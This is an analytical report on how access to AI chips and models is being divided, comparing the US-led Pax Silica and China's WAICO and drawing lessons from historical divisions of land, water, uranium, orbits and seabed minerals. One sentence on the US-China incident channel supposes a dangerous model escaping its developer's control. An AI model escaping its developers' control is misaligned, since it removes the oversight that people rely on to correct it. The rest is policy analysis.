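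The difference could matter because the ten also agreed to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on policy that favours innovation; the use of AI in key sectors; supply chains; "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs; and AI security. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. If the groups write common standards, later members may have to accept rules the first ten have already settled.

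China objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

### WAICO

By then China had founded its own group, WAICO. The Chinese government proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

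WAICO is a more formal body than Pax Silica, because it rests on a treaty that governments must ratify or accept. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation based in Shanghai that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance "for the benefit of all humanity". Its main tasks are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, also lists joint research, education, and help with using AI in industry and medicine.

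None of these descriptions includes a quantity of chips. China would find it hard to promise one, because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's and Chinese developers want those chips themselves. Open-weight models, training courses and technical standards are easier for China to share. These can be valuable to a country like Laos or Lesotho, though it would have to get the computing power to run the models from somewhere else.

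The Chinese ministry's summary does not cover which organs WAICO has, how its members vote or who can amend the agreement. Those details should be in the treaty, which Russia's foreign ministry has published, according to Klerk.ru. They will determine how much influence the smaller members have. These members could outvote China if each country has one vote and a majority decides, but if decisions need a consensus, any member, including China, could block a proposal. Beijing is the treaty's depositary, a clerical role that involves keeping the official text and recording who has joined.

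WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026), part of the country's legislature, approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first member to ratify, Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported. He promised a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. WAICO is still too new to judge what members will get from it.

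### Who belongs to which group

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ, partly because some writers count governments that attended a meeting and others count signatures. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names nine founders, including the Netherlands and the UAE. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also places both countries at the launch. ITIF counts only seven signatures in December 2025, and the Netherlands was still not listed as a signer when India joined in February.

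| Document | Date of count | Signers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 | ITIF |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 20 February 2026 | 10 | News India Times |
| Pax Silica Declaration | August 2026 | 25 | ITIF |
| AI Opportunity Statement | August 2026 | 35 | ITIF |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Tulsa Today |
| WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | 29 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
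| WAICO agreement | 9 November 2026 | 38 | Yicai |

WAICO's first 29 signers included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). None belonged to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

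An estimated 132 of the UN's 193 members are in neither group. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the American group, plus the EU and Taiwan. Adding WAICO's 38 members to the 24, and counting Kazakhstan only once because it belongs to both groups, gives 61 countries. The estimate of 132 would be slightly higher if other countries also belonged to both. It would be lower, but not below 105, if the EU's signature counted for all 27 of its members. Some of the countries in neither group have signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which does not make them members of Pax Silica.

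Not all the countries outside both groups are poor or remote. Bean reports that critics fault Pax Silica for leaving out Canada and Mexico, and for being non-binding and centred on the United States. Countries didn't split into two camps at the UN either when Russia proposed a resolution on wider access to AI in November, with 79 voting for it, 57 voting against and 42 abstaining, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site.

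### Dealing with both sides

Kazakhstan shows that a country can join both groups. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) names it among Pax Silica's members in late June. Three weeks later, one of its deputy prime ministers signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in setting up the organisation. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the San Francisco Declaration forbids joining both groups. But the signers of both texts want to cooperate on enforcing their rules on sensitive technology, and Washington could use that commitment to press a member to limit its work with Chinese companies.

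Singapore is not among the WAICO signers identified so far, and it has belonged to Pax Silica from the start. This did not bring it easier access to chips. On 15 November it promised in San Francisco to help protect sensitive technology. At almost the same time, the US Commerce Department put it on a list of five countries with extra licence requirements for advanced chips.

Three other countries on that list, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are founding members of WAICO, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The Commerce Department seems to have chosen the countries based on where it thought chips were leaking, not which group they had joined.

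### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026. After the September summit, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, Axios reported. The Business Times describes the dialogue as a practical attempt to set limits on an escalating technology contest. But the contest continued, and in the same month Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead, according to CNews.

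The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two governments described the result differently:

- Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.
- China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
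- The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

These commitments cover only how the United States and China handle AI themselves. None gives third countries chips or models, or limits what either power may sell them. Ten governments had signed the San Francisco Declaration only days earlier, which gave the two powers a clear occasion to discuss third countries. When a reporter asked whether Xi would raise the declaration with Trump, Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting.

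The incident channel could still leave other countries dependent on the United States or China for warnings. If a dangerous model escaped its developer's control, the two governments might know about it and agree on a response before anyone else heard.

### What a real division would involve

Two powers that wanted to divide access to AI could do it in several ways, and each would leave visible signs.

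The United States and China could recognise spheres of influence. The United States might stop offering its "full-stack" packages of chips and models in Central Asia, for example, while China stopped promoting Huawei's chips and its own technical standards in the Gulf. Neither government would have to publish anything, but outsiders would notice that one side's companies had stopped bidding for contracts and that the other side's offers had become less generous.

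The United States and China could also set joint limits on everyone else. Under the American country caps of 2025, a buyer who reached the limit could still have turned to Chinese chips. If both refused to let any third country have more than 50,000 H100s or their Chinese equivalents, a country that wanted more would have no other large supplier.

Shared licensing would go furthest. A joint office would have to approve every very large data centre or training run in the world, and either government could veto a project. The office would need inspectors and an American government willing to accept an international regulator. CNews reports that the US representative firmly rejected global governance of AI at the UN Security Council in September. Models would also be harder to divide than chips. Once people in a country have downloaded an open-weight model, the two powers could not take it back,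 although they could limit the chips available to run it.

There are respectable reasons to want such an agreement. If only two countries could train the most capable models, there would be fewer places where someone could steal or lose control of one, and the two could more easily check on each other than on 30 governments. The self-interested reasons are that both powers would save the money and technology they now use to win partners, and that other countries could no longer play one off against the other.

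But both leaders would have to give something up. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so an American president may see little need to share control with it. Xi has presented WAICO as an organisation for the Global South, and Chinese diplomats accuse Washington of seeking a technological monopoly. Both positions would be very hard to defend if China promised to help ration the Global South's access.

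### Why rivalry can bring better offers

Each power can also gain by winning over the other's partners, who may bring sales, minerals, electricity or support for its technical standards. An example shows how this affects the countries in between, and why a deal between the two powers would be hard to keep.

Suppose a partnership with country K is worth 10 units a year to the United States and 8 to China, while one with country L is worth 8 to the United States and 10 to China. K and L will each choose only one partner, and each could get 1 unit of benefit without either. If the powers compete, China will offer K up to 8 units in cheap chips, training or investment, so the United States has to offer slightly more than 8 to win and keeps about 2. The same happens in L with the roles reversed, so K and L each get about 8.

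Now suppose the powers agree that K belongs to the United States and L to China. Each country then has only one bidder, so an offer slightly above 1 is enough. Each power keeps about 9 instead of 2, and the 7 units it gains come entirely from the country it was bidding for.

However, the agreement is tempting to break. If China offers L only 1 unit, the United States can win L as well by offering a little more, and gain about 7 on top of the 9 it gets from K. The table shows what each power keeps per year.

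| | China keeps to the deal | China competes for both countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps to the deal | 9 each | US 0, China 16 |
| United States competes for both countries | US 16, China 0 | 2 each |

The United States does better in that year by competing, whatever China does. It gets 16 instead of 9 if China keeps the deal, and 2 instead of 0 if China competes. China faces the same choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because both powers would prefer the deal to open competition, but each has a reason to break it.

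A deal can still last if the two countries expect to keep dealing with each other for many years. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a leader values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Keeping the deal indefinitely brings 9 a year, which is worth 9/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 16 this year and, once the other side retaliates, 2 a year after that, which is worth 16 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. If the cheating takes two years to discover, the cheater gets 16 twice, and the deal holds only if δ is at least about 0.71.

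Slow discovery is a realistic problem. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, and computing power rented over the internet is even harder to detect from outside. A leader may also care less about years when someone else will be in office. The numbers in the example are invented, but in general a secret division of AI would be more fragile than one that both sides could easily check.

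A country gains little from the rivalry unless both powers want something from it. If K in the example were worth 10 to the United States and nothing to China, it would receive only 1 unit with or without a deal, because it would have no second bidder to bargain with. Many poor countries have nothing that either power urgently wants. They might do better under a US-Chinese agreement that guaranteed every country a minimum amount of computing power, though neither government has proposed one.

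Rivals can compete with threats as well as offers. Suppose the United States warns K that it would lose 5 units of existing trade by choosing China. China's best offer of 8 is then worth only 3 to K, so the United States can win by offering slightly more than 3. The Commerce Department has already threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules, so rivalry may narrow some governments' choices.

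## What happened when powers divided land, water and uranium without the people concerned?

Governments have often divided scarce resources without consulting the people who depended on them. In the four cases below, from the division of Africa in the 1880s to that of uranium in the 1940s, the people left out usually waited decades for a share of the resource or a say in decisions about it, and some never got either.

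### Africa and the Berlin Conference

Fourteen powers (twelve European states, the Ottoman Empire and the United States) signed the General Act of the Berlin Conference on 26 February 1885, after about three months of talks. The encyclopedia article *Berlin Conference* notes that no African society had a representative there. The conference's main aim was free trade in the Congo basin. The six subjects listed in the UK Parliament's *General Act of the Conference at Berlin* do not include dividing up the continent. The closest is the last, a set of rules for future occupation of the African coasts.

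Under Article 34, a power that took a new piece of coast had to notify the other signatories so that they could object, but the Africans living there had no part in this procedure. Article 35, reproduced in Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017), required the power to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where agreed, free trade. Under this "effective occupation" rule, the German Federal Foreign Office explains, raising a flag was no longer enough to claim territory.

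The German Federal Foreign Office also says the rule pushed colonial conquest from the coast into the interior. But Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* points out that Article 35 applied only to coasts, and that European powers often claimed land inland without showing that they occupied it.

European powers drew most of Africa's colonial borders after the Berlin conference, usually in treaties between two of them, such as the Anglo-German agreement of 1890 on East Africa. *It Didn't Happen at Berlin*, a 1996 essay by the historian Simon Katzenellenbogen, disputes the popular account that they divided the continent at the conference itself. Africans had some influence on the borders. Jack Paine, Xiaoyan Qiu and Joan Ricart-Huguet found in *Endogenous Colonial Borders* that older African political frontiers directly affected 62% of them, partly because Europeans learned about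 these frontiers while negotiating treaties with local rulers.

The best-known measurement of the borders' effects is in Michalopoulos and Papaioannou's *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (2016). The two economists laid modern borders over the anthropologist George Murdock's map of ethnic homelands and compared violence in split and unsplit homelands. They counted a group as split if at least a tenth of its homeland lay in a second country, as with the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania.

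The comparison would mislead if the borders had tended to cut through groups that were already different, so the economists looked for earlier differences in geography, development, institutions and culture. They explain in VoxEU that they found differences only in the size of the homelands and the area under water. In a 2013 draft of the study, which used more than 43,000 conflict events from 1997 to 2010, their most conservative estimate was that conflict was about 30% more intense where split groups lived. In the published version, they find that political violence in split homelands is more common, more severe and longer-lasting, and that neighbouring countries' armies often intervene there. Governments also discriminate more against split groups, whose members are worse off economically.

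If many borders followed old political frontiers, some of the land beside them may have been contested long before Europeans arrived. The checks make this less of a worry but can't rule it out. The comparison also measures only the harm of dividing a group. It can't measure the harm of leaving a group out of the talks, because every group in the study, split or unsplit, had been absent from Berlin.

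African governments mostly kept the borders after independence. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity resolved to respect them, because reopening one would have invited claims against many others. Eritrea and South Sudan are the main exceptions.

### The Colorado River

Seven US states divided the Colorado River in a compact signed on 24 November 1922. Each sent one commissioner, and Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, represented the federal government. The full text, in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Colorado River compact*, assigns 7.5 million acre-feet a year "in perpetuity" to the upper basin (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the lower basin (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre with water one foot deep. The upper states must also let at least 75 million acre-feet flow past Lee Ferry,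 the dividing point, in any ten years.

The commissioners assumed that an average of 16.4 million acre-feet a year reached Lee Ferry. According to Eos' *Fixing the flawed Colorado River Compact*, that figure came from measurements about 1,000 kilometres downstream and a guess that tributaries and evaporation in between cancelled each other out. Eugene Clyde La Rue, a government hydrologist who had surveyed much of the river himself, put the average at 15.0 million. He wrote to Hoover, who sent him a thank-you note. The higher estimate made agreement easier because there seemed to be more water for everyone. By 2022 the 20-year average had fallen below 13 million.

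The table shows how the compact's delivery rule shares out different flows, in millions of acre-feet a year, before anyone supplies Mexico.

| Average flow at Lee Ferry | Lower basin's share | Left for upper basin | Each basin's share if they split the flow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 (assumed in 1922) | 7.5 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 15.0 (La Rue) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 13.0 (just above the recent average) | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

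By La Rue's figure, the river had just enough water for the two basins. If the flow is only 13 million acre-feet a year, the upper basin bears the whole loss. An equal split of the actual flow would have shared the loss between them.

Mexico, where the river ends, had no part in the compact. It provided only that if the United States later recognised a Mexican right to water "as a matter of international comity", the water would come first from any surplus, and the two basins would split any shortfall equally. A 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet a year. This brought the total promised to Mexico and the two basins to 16.5 million acre-feet a year, more than even the optimistic estimate of the river's flow.

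Native American tribes had no representatives at the negotiations either. Article VII provides that the compact does not affect US obligations to them, but the compact allots them no specific amount of water. They already had a strong legal claim, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Winters v. United States* (1908) that creating a reservation also reserves water for its land. Five tribes on the lower river had to wait until 1963 for the court to decide how much water that meant, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arizona V. California* describes. The court awarded them enough to irrigate all the land they could practicably farm, about 905,000 acre-feet a year according to the Wyoming State Water Plan's *U.S. Supreme Court Litigation*. When the tribes asked for more water for land left out of the first calculation, the court refused in 1983 to reopen its decree.

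The Navajo Nation was not one of the five. University of Arizona's *Supreme Court rules the US is not required to ensure access* traces its attempts to join the case back to 1956. The Nation sued in 2003 and lost five to four in the Supreme Court in 2023. According to SCOTUSblog's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*, the court held that the Navajo treaty of 1868 reserved the necessary water but did not require the United States to take active steps to secure it. A right to water is also of little use without canals and pipes. According to a 2018 study cited in Eos, 29 tribes had enforceable rights to as much as 2.8 million acre-feet a year, over a fifth of the river's recent flow. Eos notes, however, that reservations had no infrastructure to deliver water when the states divided the river.

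Several agreements on how to run the river's reservoirs in a drought expire in 2026, including some with Mexico. The compact itself has no end date. The states can end it only by unanimous agreement, and even then existing rights would continue. After about three years of talks, the seven states had not agreed on new operating rules, so the federal government issued its own in August. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) reports that the two largest reservoirs together held less water than at any time since 1963. The department held monthly calls and formal consultations with the basin's 30 tribes, but it convened the seven state governors to broker a deal.

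The lower Colorado River states must use 1.25 million acre-feet less in both 2027 and 2028, according to Western Water's *The Decision* (2026). Arizona loses 760,000, about 27% of its normal allocation, and California loses 440,000, or 10%. The upper states face no new cuts and argue that they already use less because there is less snowmelt. Bitsóí (2026) points out in *What the new rules for a shrinking Colorado River mean* that the Navajo Nation has land in both basins. The Navajo had no part in drawing the boundary between them in 1922.

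Nevada has sued to have the federal plan redone, and Arizona has asked to join the case. Arizona is also preparing for a Supreme Court case against upper states over the compact, and that case could take more than a decade (KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026)). The three lower states have drafted a deal to share their cuts more evenly. As of 2 December, the deal did not include the Imperial Irrigation District, a Californian farm district that uses more of the river than anyone else. The district's water rights have strong legal protection, so most or all of California's cuts may fall on an agency that supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego (KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026)).

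### The Nile

Britain and Egypt made the first of the two main Nile agreements in 1929. Britain acted for Sudan, which it ruled jointly with Egypt, and for its East African colonies. According to Brookings' *The limits of the new Nile agreement*, Egypt got a yearly allocation and a veto over construction on the river and its tributaries. The agreement's text (UK Foreign Office, 1929) also limited how fast Sudan could withdraw water before 1936 and let Egyptian irrigation officials work alongside the engineer in charge there.

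Egypt and newly independent Sudan divided the rest of the Nile's water in 1959. Each kept its existing share and added part of the extra water that Egypt's planned High Dam at Aswan would make available.

| Billion cubic metres a year | 1929 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 48 | 55.5 |
| Sudan | 4 | 18.5 |
| Evaporation and other losses | none set | about 10 |
| Upstream states | 0 | 0 |
| Not yet assigned | 32 | 0 |
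| Estimated flow | 84 | 84 |

Sudan gained more than Egypt in 1959, when it could negotiate for itself. Deribe emphasises in *The 1959 agreement “For the Full Utilization of the Nile Waters”* that Ethiopia and the other upstream states, where the water comes from, were not parties. Egypt and Sudan expected these states to make claims. According to AquaPedia's *full utilization of the Nile waters*, the two countries agreed to adopt a joint position first and to divide any reduction equally. If they conceded 6 billion cubic metres to Ethiopia, for example, each would lose 3 billion, which is about 5% of Egypt's share but 16% of Sudan's. Sudan would therefore have a strong reason to resist even a modest claim.

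The upstream states never accepted the arrangement. Julius Nyerere's government in Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) refused after independence to be bound by the 1929 terms. From 2010, Ethiopia, Uganda, Rwanda, Tanzania, Kenya and Burundi signed a framework agreement on equitable use of the Nile, which came into force in 2024 but does not assign water volumes to any country. Egypt and Sudan stayed out, and Daily News Egypt (2014) reported that they were still affirming their commitment to the 1959 shares.

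Ethiopia got further by building a large dam on the Blue Nile, which it began in 2011 without Egypt's consent and inaugurated in 2025. The dam mainly generates electricity, so once its reservoir is full, it changes the timing of the flow more than the total. But Egypt, which had a veto on paper, now depends partly on how Ethiopia runs the dam, especially in a drought.

### Uranium in 1944

On 13 June 1944, the United States and Britain agreed to create the Combined Development Trust to obtain uranium and thorium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, chaired it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he aimed to control the world market in uranium ore.

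The richest known source of uranium was in the Belgian Congo. In an exchange of notes published by the U.S. State Department, Belgium promised to keep effective control of the ore in all its territory, "for the protection of civilization". The Trust was to buy the ore under a contract with the agent of the mining company Union Minière. The two powers also promised that Belgium could take part on equitable terms if they later used the ore for commercial energy. The Congolese, some of whom dug the ore, had no part in the negotiations and received no such promise.

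Even a partner could be denied equal access. Minutes published by the U.S. State Department record that wartime uranium ore went to the United States for weapons, leaving Britain without a reserve. After the war, officials tried to agree that Britain would face no restrictions on industrial or commercial use of atomic energy. But in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets even with allies, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

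Groves (1945) calculated that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium. The monopoly was less secure than this figure suggested, because South Africa and Sweden had large lower-grade deposits, and the group did not control Sweden's, which made up about 40% of the lower-grade category. Groves also told the committee overseeing the Trust that governments around the world were nationalising their uranium.

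The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, using uranium from its own territory and eastern Europe. In 1948 Groves was still claiming that it lacked the industry and skills to come close. A shortage of ore probably slowed the Soviet project at first. Yuli Khariton, one of its leading scientists, later recalled that uranium seized in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. Control of the ore may therefore have delayed the bomb's spread, but it did not confine the bomb to two countries. Governments later turned to treaties and inspections to limit its spread.

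### How far AI resembles these cases

These four cases are famous partly because they caused trouble, so they cannot show how often excluding people leads to a bad result. The Colorado overestimate does not show that exclusion leads to mistakes, because the commission had access to the figures of La Rue, a US government scientist. Giving seats to Mexico and the tribes might have exposed the shortage, but it might also have increased the temptation to assume the river carried more water.

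Of these cases, the Berlin Conference is the least like the division of access to AI. Colonial powers took land that people were already using and then ruled those people by force. A country that cannot buy American chips keeps everything it had before, although it may fall behind its competitors. The Congo's uranium ore is a closer parallel, but more to the minerals and data used for AI than to chips, because in each case something valuable leaves the country on terms its people did not set.

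Chips also lose their importance much faster than land or water. Epoch AI estimates that sales of computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will make up only about 6% of it in three years (1/2.5³). A country that got none of today's chips but a fair share of every later sale would then be only about 6% short of its fair share. Unlike a bad border, a bad division of chips can therefore in principle correct itself as new chips are sold.

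But later chip sales favour countries that already have computing power. The United States has most of the world's computing power, and its share is still growing. This is because companies that already have data centres, electricity, customers and revenue are best placed to buy the next generation of chips, not because the old chips last. A country that first gets permission to import chips in 2029 may have little infrastructure to run them on, like a tribe with water rights but no canal.

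Washington has found export rules easy to change. It dropped the country caps within months and the order against Anthropic within weeks. The Colorado compact, by contrast, can be ended only if all seven states agree. Easily changed rules help excluded countries when a new president relaxes them, but they also make those countries' access less secure. A Malaysian company has no entitlement to next year's chips comparable to Arizona's claim to its water, which the state can defend in court.

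It also matters whether an excluded country can find another supplier. Egypt has no substitute for the Nile, but the Soviet Union found other uranium, and a country refused American chips can try Huawei. Huawei's small output makes it a weak alternative for large projects for now. American models are easier to replace than American chips because Chinese open-weight models are available. The uranium case suggests that restrictions give excluded powers a strong reason to develop their own supply, but not that small countries can do so, since it was the Soviet Union that broke the monopoly.

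Early shares are hard to reopen in AI too, though this applies less to export licences than to what people build around them. In Africa, on the Colorado and on the Nile, governments, farms and cities came to depend on the first division, and those who would lose from a new one could block or delay it. AI already has some arrangements of this kind, such as data centres worth billions of dollars, long supply contracts and technical standards, which will be much harder to change than a licensing rule.

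A more practical lesson from the Colorado is that fixed volumes become unsuitable when supply changes. Seven and a half million acre-feet became too large a promise as the river shrank. The American country caps would have become too small, because the supply of chips was growing. Fifty thousand H100s was about 0.3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. By the end of 2027, when the cap was due to expire, it would be about 0.05% if the total kept growing 2.5 times a year. A cap set as a percentage of world supply would have avoided this, and so would a short cap with a fixed date for renegotiation.

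Excluded parties do not always get a share in the end. Mexico got a treaty, five tribes had a court that could overrule the states, and Ethiopia controlled the upper river, but the Congolese had nothing similar in 1944. No international court can order the United States or China to supply a third country with chips, so most excluded states would need some other form of pressure.

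## Have rules for other scarce resources given latecomers a share?

International rules have often promised latecomers a share of a scarce resource, but many latecomers could not afford to use it. Most countries, for example, have a reserved position for a communications satellite, but very few have used theirs. Latecomers did better when they could vote to improve the rules, or when they had something the leading states or companies needed.

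The excluded took no part in negotiating the Colorado compact or the 1944 uranium deal. In the four cases below, poorer countries helped negotiate at least some of the rules.

### Satellite orbits and frequencies

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth once a day, so it appears fixed in the sky. A dish on the ground can point at it permanently, which makes the orbit useful for television and communications. But satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other, so the orbit has limited room. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs the procedures for sharing it.

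The basic rule for satellite positions and frequencies is first come, first served. A government tells the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) which position and frequencies it wants, then negotiates with governments whose earlier satellites might suffer interference. Once the ITU has recorded the new satellite, later applicants have to avoid interfering with it. The ITU says the rule was meant to encourage efficient use. Nobody owns a position, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim space as territory, and positions are not auctioned. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (2026) adds that each government decides which companies may use the positions registered in its name.

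This rule favours countries that apply early, whether or not they have a satellite. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) describes a flood of filings for "paper satellites", which exist only as applications. A few poor countries benefited too. Tonga claimed 16 positions in the late 1980s, kept about six after protests, and leased them to foreign companies.

In December 1976, Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries met in Bogotá and claimed the geostationary orbit above their territories. The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, argues that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource, not part of outer space. Keeping a satellite above Ecuador would have required Ecuador's permission. The stretches above the high seas would have been the "common heritage of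 mankind".

The argument from gravity is weak because every orbit around the Earth depends on gravity. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because the 1967 treaty stopped countries from owning the orbit but did not stop a few of them from filling it. The claim failed, and at an ITU conference in 2015, 17 countries, including the United States, Germany and France, were still formally refusing to recognise it.

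Developing countries had more success demanding guaranteed places, partly because they had a majority in the ITU. *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, by Foggia and Mendas, reports that a 1977 conference gave each country outside the Americas ten channels for satellite television, and that the Americas followed in 1983. A second plan, in 1988, reserved an orbital position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth for each country, for general communications within its own territory. The ITU protects these reservations from interference and does not cancel them if they go unused, according to Wang's *Introduction to BSS & FSS Plans*.

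Most of the satellite positions reserved under the 1988 plan have gone unused. A report by the ITU (2023) lists about 230 in each of two frequency ranges. Governments had converted nine in the lower range (about 4%) and 15 in the upper range (about 6%) for actual use. These belonged to ten countries: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. France had six of the nine in the lower range, five of them for overseas territories. The ITU's list does not support the claim by Foggia and Mendas, who work for the satellite operator Eutelsat, that "many countries" have converted their reservations.

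These figures understate how many countries use satellites, since a government can rent capacity from a foreign operator or apply for other frequencies. They do show that a reservation is worth little without the money to use it. A communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few small countries have enough customers at home to pay for one. Pooling resources helps, as with RASCOM, an organisation of African states that had two networks registered in each frequency range through Côte d'Ivoire. But France and Russia had filed 47 of the 126 networks registered in the upper range, some of those 47 for international operators.

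Reserved places can also lose their value while they stand empty. In the television plan, the ITU admitted more and more extra networks under a rule that treated a government's failure to reply in time as agreement. In 2000, even the worst-protected part of Malawi's coverage was 3.2 decibels better than the plan's standard. By 2023 it was 18.5 decibels worse than the standard, so the calculated interference was about 70 times the level allowed.

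Latecomers' votes made a difference in the sharing of satellite orbital slots. ITU members, who have one vote each, agreed in 2019 to let countries with badly degraded slots apply for new ones. By 2023, 41 countries had applied. Malawi's new slot, at its weakest point, was 1.5 decibels better than the standard. According to ITU's *Reports called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), the 2023 conference also decided that silence would no longer count as consent to serious interference with these slots.

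The 1988 plan is also outdated because it assumes ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, much larger than those most customers now use. Seven ITU members, including Eritrea, Tajikistan and Timor-Leste, still had no reserved position under the plan in March 2025, mainly because they joined after 1988. The ITU had warned two years earlier that new networks were making it harder to find room for these countries.

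### The deep seabed

The deep ocean floor holds potato-sized lumps of rock, called nodules, that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage its minerals. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) puts the Authority's area at around 54% of the world's oceans.

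To explore for nodules under the convention, an applicant from a rich country must propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own planned mining company, the Enterprise. If the applicant split an area worth 100 into parts worth 70 and 30, it would probably be left with the 30, whereas an equal split guarantees it 50. The method works less well if the applicant knows something that its data do not show.

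The United States and other industrial countries rejected the original mining terms. Governments rewrote them in 1994, before the convention came into force. They dropped compulsory transfers of technology, limits on production and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They also changed the voting in the Authority's 36-member council so that a majority within any of four groups can block an important decision. The main consumers of the minerals and the main investors each have a group, but so do developing countries. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States never did, although the new terms set aside a council seat for it.

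Several developing countries, including Nauru, Tonga, the Cook Islands and China, have sponsored exploration in reserved areas. Nauru and Tonga did not have the money to explore themselves, so they sponsored companies that now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. No one has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so there has been no mining income to share, and the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining.

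Tired of waiting, The Metals Company turned to American law in early 2025, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law that treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The company's first application for a mining permit covered about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that a later one covered about 65,000.

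Conservation groups sued in September 2026 over the US government's certification of an exploration application, arguing that it had withheld the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). A decision on an exploration licence and mining permit is due by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The United States has no treaty duty to share mining proceeds with the Authority. The concessions of 1994 brought in most of the rich countries but not the United States, which now threatens to make the system irrelevant.

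### Nuclear technology

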